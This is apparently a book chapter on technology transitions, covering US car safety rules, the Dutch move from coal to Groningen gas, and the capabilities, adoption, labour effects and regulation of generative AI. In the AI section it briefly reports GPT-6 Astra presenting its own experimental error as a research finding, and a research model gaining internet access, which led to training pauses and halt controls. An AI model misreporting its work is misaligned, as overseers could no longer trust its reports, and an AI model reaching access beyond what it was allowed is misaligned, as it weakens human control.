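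States began by identifying vehicles and limiting their speed. In 1901 New York required owners to register their cars, and Connecticut set a statewide speed limit. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driving licences in 1903, but many early licences only proved that the driver had paid a fee. Rhode Island began testing drivers in 1908, while South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954. A national conference produced a model traffic code for the states in 1926. In 1927 Massachusetts began requiring liability insurance, which pays the people a driver injures. New York was the next state to require it, in 1956.

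Federal figures show how the danger changed.

| Year | Traffic deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24.1 |
| 1930 | 31,000 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 33,000 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 33,000 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 36,000 | 5.1 |
| 1966 | 51,000 | 5.5 |
| 1980 | 51,000 | 3.3 |

Deaths per mile driven fell by almost 80% between 1921 and 1960, before the federal government set any safety standards for cars. Better roads, brakes, traffic signals and medical care all helped, as did having fewer pedestrians on the roads. But people drove so much more that the total number of deaths still rose.

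Cities could adopt street rules on their own, at little cost, and change them if they failed. The car industry also wanted these rules, whereas safer cars would have cost manufacturers money. A single city could hardly dictate the design of a product sold nationwide, though states did require basic equipment such as lights and brakes. The safety of people inside a car during a crash received little attention, partly because the industry and many safety experts blamed accidents on careless behaviour and saw education as the remedy.

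From the 1940s, researchers such as Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash, showed that many crash victims died because they hit something hard or sharp inside the vehicle. Designers could fix this without changing how people drove. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, made the case to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and the resulting scandal helped the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act pass in 1966. From 1968, new cars had to meet the first standards under the act, which covered features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse on impact.

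The death rate fell by about 3.5% a year between 1966 and 1980, slightly more slowly than between 1921 and 1960, so the totals alone do not prove that the standards worked. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Comparing similar crashes in cars with and without particular features gives better evidence. The federal road safety agency used such comparisons to estimate that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, over half of them through seat belts.

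Pollution rules came at about the same time. Chemists had linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust by the early 1950s, but national exhaust limits began only with the 1968 models. To meet stricter limits, carmakers began fitting new cars with catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust, in 1975. Most cars on the road were still older models. Although the law required emission controls in every new car, Nakicenovic found that they took about ten years to spread from 1% to half of the cars in use.

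### The five dates

| Date | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1896, when the Duryea company sold 13 cars |
| Adoption by half | Mid-1920s, by households; about 1917, by share of road vehicles |
| First general rule | 1901, for registration in New York and speed in Connecticut |
| First enforced rule | 1901, for registration |
| Old system at a tenth of its peak | About 1930 off farms; about 1960 on farms |

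The institutional lag is five years, the shortest of the cases so far, because registration was easy to enforce and did little to restrict drivers. If the lag is instead measured from 1896 to the first federal standards for car design, it is 72 years, longer than British textile workers waited for effective factory inspection.

On an X-curve, the lines for city horses and cars cross during the First World War. Experimentation lasted from the 1890s until the Model T brought acceleration, and institutionalisation was well under way by the mid-1920s. The closest thing to chaos was the fight over street use, which arose from the growth of motor transport. The horse trade shrank fairly quietly, as owners stopped replacing their horses without any government planning a phase-out.

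By the 1930s the car had become the regime. Many states reserved fuel taxes for roads, and from 1956 the federal government used federal fuel taxes to pay for the interstate highways. Local building codes required parking spaces, and developers built suburbs that residents could hardly use without a car. In the book edited by Wesche and Hendriks, Geels lists car sharing, bicycle clubs and working from home among today's niche alternatives. Electric cars disturb less of this system than these alternatives do. *Disruption in Sustainability Transitions* (2026) points out that they can change the technology while keeping the habits built around private cars. Their owners still need roads, parking spaces and enough money to buy a car.

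## The Dutch switch from coal to natural gas, 1959 to 1975, and the later end of Groningen gas

The Dutch government planned the end of coal mining, whereas American horse owners gave up their animals one at a time and no government set an end date. Between 1959 and 1975 the Netherlands built a national natural gas system and closed all its coal mines. The switch relied on the Groningen gas field. Extraction there later caused earthquakes, and the state took far longer to decide to close the field than to bring it into use.

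### A gas field and its owners

In 1959 NAM, a joint venture of Shell and Esso (now ExxonMobil), found natural gas near Slochteren, in the northern province of Groningen. The field turned out to hold about 2,800 billion cubic metres, more than any other in Europe. NAM needed a concession from the state to extract the gas, and the government used this to bargain for a share.

Under the 1963 agreement, NAM held 60% of the partnership that produced the gas, and State Mines, the state-owned coal company, held 40%. A new company, Gasunie, built the main pipelines and sold the gas. Shell and Esso each owned 25% of Gasunie, State Mines owned 40% and the state owned 10% directly. Counting taxes and other payments, the state received about 70% of the profits.

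Dutch officials had discussed natural gas since the 1940s and knew how Americans used it, according to *A Dutch Revolution* (Gales, 2013). Gales disputes the popular story, repeated by the energy magazine FORESIGHT, that nobody knew what to do with so much gas until an Exxon engineer thought of piping it to homes. The officials did lean towards selling it to chemical plants and greenhouses, while Esso argued for households. Esso prevailed partly because Dutch housing experts were already complaining about cold homes.

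The planners tied the price of gas to the prices of competing fuels and charged large users less per unit. They expected nuclear power to take over soon, so they wanted to sell the gas while it still fetched a good price.

### Converting the kitchens

Most Dutch households already had a connection for town gas, which was made from coal and used for cooking and hot water. Natural gas contains about twice as much energy per cubic metre, so burners designed for town gas could not burn it safely. Because one pipe could not deliver both gases, crews converted one district at a time, adapting or replacing the appliances in every home before switching the district over. The industry founded an institute to help with the conversion, according to Kiwa's *How the Dutch all-electric ambition was caught up by reality*. The work began in late 1963 and was largely complete by 1968. By the early 1970s,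 roughly three-quarters of households had natural gas.

Heating changed more slowly. About 5% of homes had central heating around 1960 and 35% in 1975, and the share passed half only in 1980. Gales traces the low starting point to housing policy. After the war, the government kept rents low so that wages could stay low too, and builders designed small homes with one heated room. In polls, most people said they were content with this. They wanted cars and stereos more than warm bedrooms, and the gas price for small users was not low enough to make owners of coal stoves eager to switch. Central heating spread first in new social housing, where residents did not choose the heating system.

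*De liquidatie van de kolenmijnbouw in Limburg* (Molkenboer, 1971) gives figures for the whole energy supply, including fuel for seagoing ships, in millions of tonnes of coal equivalent. One million tonnes of coal equivalent is the energy in a million tonnes of coal.

| Year | Coal and other solid fuels | Of which Dutch coal | Oil | Natural gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 16.4 | 11.2 | 4.5 | – |
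| 1960 | 16.1 | 8.4 | 15.1 | 0.4 |
| 1965 | 13.5 | 7.7 | 29.0 | 1.7 |
| 1970 | 9.4 | 2.3 | 46.6 | 15.2 |
| 1975 (forecast) | 4.5 | 0 | 58.0 | 36.5 |

Coal's share of the total had already fallen from 78% in 1950 to 31% in 1965, when gas supplied only 4%. Oil had met most of the growth in demand. Groningen gas then sped up coal's decline.

Gas grew faster than planners expected, but sources differ on how large its share of energy use became. Gales says that planners projected a 50% share for 1975 and that the country reached 70%. The forecast in the table implies only 36%. Leaving out ships' fuel would close only a small part of the gap, so the 70% probably refers to a narrower market than all energy use.

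### Closing the Limburg mines

In December 1965 the economics minister, Joop den Uyl, announced that coal mining in South Limburg, the country's only mining region, would end. Molkenboer, a senior official at the ministry, explains the reasoning. Wages made up two-thirds of the cost of Dutch coal, American coal was cheaper to mine, and larger ships had made it cheaper to import. Dutch steelmakers and power stations were not obliged to buy local coal. The remaining argument for the mines was that they protected the country if oil imports stopped, but Groningen gas could do that at lower cost.

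The mines and their coke plants employed 55,000 people in 1958 and still employed 45,000 in 1965. That was a quarter of all men's jobs in South Limburg and half of those in its eastern mining district. The table combines closure years with job counts from Jochems's *Vijf jaar mijnsluiting en de gevolgen voor het personeel* (1971). Mergers, coke plant closures and early cuts eliminated about another 12,000 jobs.

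| Mine or company | Coal production ended | Jobs lost or due to go |
|---|---|---|
| Maurits (state) | 1967 | 8,000 |
| Wilhelmina (state) | 1969 | 3,800 |
| Domaniale | 1969 | 2,100 |
| Willem-Sophia | 1970 | 1,500 |
| Emma-Hendrik (state) | 1973 | 8,500 |
| Laura and Julia | 1974 | 2,900 |
| Oranje-Nassau, remaining mines | 1974 | 6,000 |

Den Uyl promised that no mine would close without enough replacement work. When the government announced the closure of the Maurits mine, it also announced that the vehicle maker DAF would open a factory nearby, which was to provide 6,000 jobs. It subsidised other employers who moved to the region and paid ex-miners 60% of the difference between their old and new wages for one to two and a half years. Molkenboer put the total cost of the closures to the state at about 1.75 billion guilders, then roughly $500 million.

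State Mines planned its job cuts around age, as *Het gecoördineerde personeelsafvloeiingsbeleid voor de nog resterende jaren van het mijnsluitingsproces* (Hellemans, 1971) describes. Underground workers could retire at 55, and those who lost their jobs could get support for up to five years before that. If mining stopped at the end of 1974, men born after 1924 would be too young to qualify, and the oldest of them, in their forties, would struggle to find other work. State Mines therefore tried first to find other jobs for men just too young for early retirement, and by mid-1970 hardly any underground workers born between 1925 and 1930 were left in its mines. Companies that had opened factories in Limburg to hire young miners complained.

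The mines shed staff faster than planned. Officials had expected to cut 10,000 to 12,000 jobs in the first three or four years, but 30,000 went in five. Jochems counts 33,500 departures in that time, including people hired after 1965:

- 40% went to other employers, and 10% to State Mines' own chemical plants.
- 32% retired or received support until they could.
- 12% were foreign workers who returned home.
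- 6% went into subsidised workshops, mostly for people with disabilities.

Jochems concludes that almost nobody became unemployed through dismissal. However, Jochems and Hellemans both worked for State Mines and wrote in 1970, during a boom and before the last third of the job cuts.

Nijsten's *Evaluatie van het regionaal-economisch beleid in het herstructureringsgebied Zuid-Limburg na de mijnsluiting* covers the whole region up to 1978 and is much more critical. Companies that received subsidies between 1966 and 1969 had planned 14,894 jobs but created 6,191, and ex-miners held only about half of those. DAF employed 2,500 people in 1969 instead of the planned 3,500. Because employers got money for hiring ex-miners, other job seekers lost out. By 1977 male unemployment was 7.6%, and men aged 19 to 24 made up 30% of male job seekers, up from 20% in 1966. The government had given up promising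 a job for every miner and hoped only to keep unemployment from rising further.

Later assessments are more favourable. Cobbenhagen and Severijns's *Towards knowledge intensive regional economy* counts 44,000 lost mining jobs and 30,000 in related industries, but describes a strong revival since the late 1970s. IDDRI and Climate Strategies' *Coal Transition in the Netherlands* (2017) dates the region's reconversion from 1965 to 1990. The earlier and later views can both be right, because the plan protected most miners from unemployment while the next generation waited a decade or more for new industries. The grievance has also lasted, and DutchNews.nl's *Former mining towns want compensation from private owners* (2025) reports that local towns want money from the former private mining companies, which they say did nothing for the region after the mines closed.

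### Why the switch was fast

The Dutch case often comes up in debates about how fast energy transitions can be. Several of the conditions behind its speed are fairly common. Gas replaced other fuels in existing uses such as cooking. The end state was also familiar, because American cities had already switched from town gas to natural gas. Hybrid corn and the first electric motors had similar advantages.

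Having so few decision-makers is less common. A ministry, two oil companies and State Mines settled who would own the gas, where it would go and what it would cost, though they still needed many others to carry out the plan. Bertelsen (2021), in *Governing European Heat Transitions*, compares the Dutch and British gas grids with Danish district heating and finds that all three depended on coordinating scattered organisations and on some public ownership. The networks' purposes also changed during construction, so "known end state" should not be taken too literally.

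State Mines was in an even rarer position. It owned the largest coal mines and a large share of the gas, so the company that lost most from the closures also gained from the new fuel. Its chemical plants, which switched from coke-oven gas to natural gas and oil products, hired some of its miners. The state could expect decades of gas income while it paid for pensions and retraining. Private mine owners had less reason to close quickly. Nijsten quotes a former union leader who recalled that the American company Burroughs wanted to come to Limburg but needed workers from three mines, at least two of them private. State subsidies kept the private mines profitable, so their owners kept them open, and Burroughs built its factories in Belgium.

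Luck helped too. In 1965 Dutch employers were short of workers, and many miners were close to retirement age, which was unusually low. The gain for households was probably less important than it looks in hindsight, because people were content with their old heating. They had little choice about the conversion, and it took little effort on their part.

### Earthquakes and the end of extraction

Groningen's output peaked at more than 80 billion cubic metres a year in the mid-1970s, according to Natural Gas World's *Goodbye Groningen* (2024). Extracting gas lowers the pressure in the porous rock that holds it, so the rock compacts under the weight above. Where it compacts unevenly along old faults, the faults can slip, causing earthquakes. After a small earthquake near Assen in 1986, the geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction. Industry experts dismissed the idea, and officials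 accepted the link only in 1993, when they still expected the quakes to stay small.

On 16 August 2012 an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. The quakes start only about three kilometres down, so even a moderate one can crack walls. In January 2013 the mining regulator advised cutting production as far and as fast as was realistic. The minister ordered more research first, and that year output rose from about 48 to 54 billion cubic metres. Many residents took this as confirmation that the government cared more about gas income than their safety. They also had to claim compensation from NAM, the company that had caused the damage, and many waited years for repairs.

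The government capped production from 2014. After another strong quake in January 2018, it decided to end extraction by 2030, and later brought the date forward. It kept to this plan even when gas prices soared in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Regular production stopped in October 2023. DutchNews.nl's *Senate votes to end gas drilling in Groningen this year* (2024) reports that the mines minister restarted production for two days during a cold snap in January 2024. In April the Senate passed a law closing the field permanently, with about 450 billion cubic metres still in the ground.

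A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the oil companies had structurally ignored the interests of people in Groningen. The government then promised the region 22 billion euros over 30 years, and New Energy Coalition's *Senate approves Groningen Act* reports that this commitment is now law.

Converting the country's kitchens took about five years, from 1963 to 1968. Ending extraction also took about five years after the government decided on it in 2018, though caps had already more than halved output by then. That decision came 32 years after Van der Sluis's first warning and almost six years after the Huizinge earthquake. Groningen gas was hard to replace because millions of Dutch appliances were built for it, and it contains more nitrogen than most imported gas. Gasunie had to expand its plants for adding nitrogen to imports before the field could close. This difficulty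 does not explain why output rose in 2013.

### The five dates

| Date | Natural gas in the Netherlands |
|---|---|
| First commercial use | 1963, for Groningen gas |
| Adoption by half | Between 1965 and 1968, by households converted |
| First general rule | 1810, under the existing mining law |
| First enforced rule | Before the first sale, through the concession system |
| Old system at a tenth of its peak | 1974, by Dutch coal mined |

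The institutional lag is zero because an old law already required a state concession for mining, but that law did little about earthquakes. From 2003, a new mining act required companies to report the risk of ground movement. The government first limited Groningen's output for safety in 2014, 51 years after sales began.

The last date refers to coal mining because coal use never fell as far. Steelworks kept importing coal, and power stations returned to it after the oil crises of the 1970s. The ministry studied reopening the Limburg mines but concluded in 1978 that the prospects were poor.

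### Both lines of the X-curve

| Dynamic | First switch, from coal to gas |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | Mechanised mining; shafts for a new mine, Beatrix, dug from 1958 to 1962 and then abandoned |
| Destabilisation | Cheap oil and American coal, from the late 1950s |
| Chaos | None on a national scale |
| Breakdown | Mine closures, 1967 to 1974 |
| Phase-out | Planned from December 1965 |
| Experimentation | Little, beyond small Dutch gas fields |
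| Acceleration | Conversion of homes, 1963 to 1968 |
| Emergence | Gasunie and its pipelines, from 1963 |
| Institutionalisation | Agreements on ownership and prices, by 1963; gas heating in new social housing |
| Stabilisation | Mid-1970s |

The X-curve fits this case well in outline, but several dynamics occurred in a different order than in the model. Planned phase-out began before breakdown and largely replaced chaos. On the rising line, the main institutions were in place before most people had used the gas, because planners could copy a system that worked elsewhere without waiting for experiments.

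After 2012 Groningen gas moved to the falling line of the X-curve, a model the earthquakes helped inspire. This time the alternatives on the rising line were far behind. Oxenaar and Bosman, who studied the Dutch energy transition, link the country's slow growth in renewable energy partly to institutions built around gas and to close ties between government and the industry. When the field closed, most Dutch homes still had gas heating, by then supplied largely by imports. The government aimed for all homes to be heated without natural gas by 2050.

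## Generative AI and AI agents since 2022

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Most people first noticed it in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers have since built AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. The abilities of the best models have changed within months, use has spread over a few years, and organisations and laws have changed more slowly. No economy has yet finished adopting generative AI, so planners have no working example to copy, as Dutch planners in the 1960s did when they copied a gas system already used in American cities.

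### Capability

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a model works out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles that people can do without training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task was solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% in May 2025. By the end of that year the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. ARC Prize's current results show Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scoring 89.2% in June 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 95.8% in November.

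ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter, while the best standard score was 79%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

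The standard set-up compares models on equal terms, and the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. Scores rose very fast with both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, the model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Cheaper models also score much lower. An October 2026 version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 and only 6% on ARC-AGI-3.

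A test closer to paid work is TasteVal, which measures how well a model chooses experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight research problems and recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. The person or model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared each model with the best human attempt:

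Compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score / chip hours the model needed to reach the same score

If an expert reaches a score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

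A doubling every three months would be a sixteenfold gain in a year, but the faster trend covers only about nine months of model releases. In the same experiment, the quality of the models' final results relative to the expert's grew much more slowly. It rose by about 77% a year, doubling every 14.6 months, and its growth did not speed up. A model can therefore reach the expert's result much sooner without producing a much better final result.

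TasteVal's tasks also come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though the drop could be due to chance with so few tasks. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a wholly new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

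Choosing what to study may be harder for AI than choosing the next experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in that area in 2026. The agents often found the right directions but did worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed 415 experiments based on recent papers. The study could not show that the models' first choices were better than the experiments they had written down first.

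The research group Epoch AI tested models more directly by giving them its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October 2026 the two leading models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains why this still counts as failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have to find and fix such a mistake before using the work.

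In November Epoch tested six models, including two new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The group had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try. If employers use AI alone only once its work needs no correction, scores could rise steadily for a long time while a job changes little, and then the job could change suddenly. But models can be far ahead in one field and unreliable in another. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures in the same autumn that they failed Epoch's office tasks.

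### Adoption

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use at home and at work. In August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, 39.4% of adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). A year later, 54.6% had. The internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer 20% after three (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

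The comparison is useful but favors AI. A family in the early 1980s had to spend a large sum on a computer, while ChatGPT was free and ran on the phone or computer most people already had. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI began selling developers access to an earlier language model, GPT-3, would also add two years to AI's adoption time. Somebody who has asked a chatbot one question counts the same as somebody who works with it all day. The number of users therefore overstates the amount of use, as it did with Iowa's farmers and their trial plots.

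Later figures differ so much that they can seem to describe different technologies.

| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies regularly using AI in at least one function | 89% | McKinsey, May–June 2026 |
| American adults using generative AI in personal or work life | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, May 2026 |
| US employees using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup, August 2026 |
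| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit | 37% | McKinsey, May–June 2026 |
| US employees using AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | Gallup, August 2026 |
| US business establishments using AI | 25% | Census Bureau, reported December 2026 |
| US employees using AI at work daily | 16% | Gallup, August 2026 |

Much of the gap between the business figures comes from company size. The Census Bureau surveys businesses of all sizes, and most American businesses are very small. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people, more than a third of whom worked for organisations with yearly revenue of at least $1 billion. Within the Census survey, about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 21% of those with five to nine, according to figures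 that Willison (2026) compiled in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

Estimates of AI adoption can differ widely and all be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a town has ten companies, one with 910 employees and nine with ten each, and only the largest uses AI. Then 10% of companies use AI, but 91% of workers are employed by a company that does. If half of the largest company's staff have tried AI and 150 use it daily, then 46% of the town's workers have tried it and 15% use it daily. Jeffrey Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found the same pattern in surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI.

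Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. The Bureau then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026 it changed the question again, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. Nobody yet knows whether this affects the answers. The rise from 18% to 25% in about a year under the broader question is probably mostly real.

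The share of US employees who use AI at work daily rose by more than half in a year, while the share who use it at least a few times a year rose by less than a fifth. Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, reported that 10% used it daily in August 2025 and 45% used it at least a few times a year. A year later, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* put these figures at 16% and 53%. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one of the three surveys it follows found a fall in work use.

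Some observers see the slow growth of daily use as normal and consistent with what earlier research would predict. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology newsletter, 2026) calls the pattern boring, since most people wait until a new tool is obviously useful. That description fits daily use at work better than it fits the share of adults who have tried AI, which grew unusually quickly.

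### Reorganisation

Most organisations have added AI to their existing ways of working, much as mill owners once attached electric motors to their old shafts. According to Gallup, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI said in May 2026 that it had helped their productivity. Only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked.

The profit figures are consistent with this. In 2026, 37% of McKinsey's respondents reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, about the same as the year before, even though more companies were using AI widely. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of their operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Almost three-quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

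This weakly supports the lesson of the electric factory. The group had only 92 members, who reported on themselves, and well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money. Managers also can't easily tell how much profit came from AI. Even where AI helps, profit could stay flat if competitors have it too and customers get lower prices.

Organisations have changed more in software than in most other fields. Nearly a third of respondents said their company had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build its own with AI, but a fifth said the cost of running AI had limited its use. Cost also limited the use of electric motors, since many factories could not buy cheap power until utilities built large stations. Companies are now building data centres, the equivalent for AI. Goldman Sachs expects global AI-related investment to exceed $1 trillion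 in 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

### Jobs

So far there is no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the results, in which 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment in Europe and the United States.

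The strongest evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of millions of American workers to compare jobs that involve many tasks AI can do, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed jobs. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

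The 19% is a gap between two groups, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If both groups started at 100 workers and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the more exposed group at about 89. Some of the gap may come from employers hiring fewer people, which a count of layoffs would not include.

Critics have offered other explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The timing also raises doubts about AI as the cause, because very few businesses were using it when the gap began to open. In September 2023, only 3.7% told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

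Several checks count against these objections. An earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative decline after controlling for shocks that affected whole firms. The result held when technology companies were excluded, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks rather than helping with them. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level workers in exposed jobs did worse.

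I find this persuasive as evidence that something is wrong in the entry-level market for these jobs, but less persuasive as a measure of how much of the problem AI caused. The study follows jobs that AI happens to suit, and AI use was not randomly assigned among employers. But the gap has kept widening as AI use has grown, which fits AI as a cause better than a single shock in 2022. The finding is also compatible with the Census answers, because a business that hires one graduate instead of two may well report no change.

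Companies' layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off more than a million people in a typical month. The monthly totals also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 planned cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable between those months, so companies must have changed how they explained layoffs as well as what they planned.

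Managers have overestimated AI's effect on staffing too. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The share expecting a reduction has since risen to 39%. American businesses have underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. The share using it in the latest Census figures was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had predicted six months earlier.

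### Laws, promises and pauses

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. Its rules on AI-generated text, images and sound took effect in January 2023, and from that August companies had to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public. These rules mainly protect the state's control over information.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, covers more risks and arrives in stages.

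| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | No change |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

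The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. The high-risk rules are the part of the act that would most directly protect a job applicant or borrower, and they will now start more than five years after ChatGPT's launch. Britain's Parliament also passed factory laws decades before it made them effective, but the problem there was a lack of inspectors, whereas in Europe nobody had worked out in detail what compliance meant.

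The US federal government has relied more on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. This timetable is quicker than lawmaking usually is, but the commitments are not legally binding.

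AI companies can act faster still when something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the changes that followed. Training of these models now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Models must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

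OpenAI responded within days, faster than any legislature could have. But the company itself decided what counted as a serious problem, how long to stop and when it was safe to resume. Its competitors did not have to stop as well, which puts any one company at a disadvantage if it pauses for long. The pauses are evidence that a developer can interrupt its own work, but they don't show that anyone else can make it do so.

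### Permission in stages

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct. Two American cases, one in medicine and one in transport, apply this advice by letting an AI system do more as evidence accumulates, or less if it fails.

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes how the checks on the system loosen.

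| Patients | What a doctor does |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample |

The 60th patient is as well protected as if the AI only drafted suggestions. The 300th may start treatment before a doctor notices a mistake, and a doctor may never look at the 5,000th patient's prescription. The checks loosen according to the number of patients treated rather than on a set date, so a slow start does not loosen them early.

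These thresholds are high enough to catch common errors. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 20, the first 100 patients would almost certainly reveal it. If it made one with one patient in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes in the first 100 patients and about a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. This is acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do lasting harm, but the same thresholds would be far too low for drugs with rare but deadly side effects. When software changes every few months, 500 good decisions by one version are also weaker evidence about the next.

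Permission can also be withdrawn, as happened with Waymo's driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several cars entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Fortune (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

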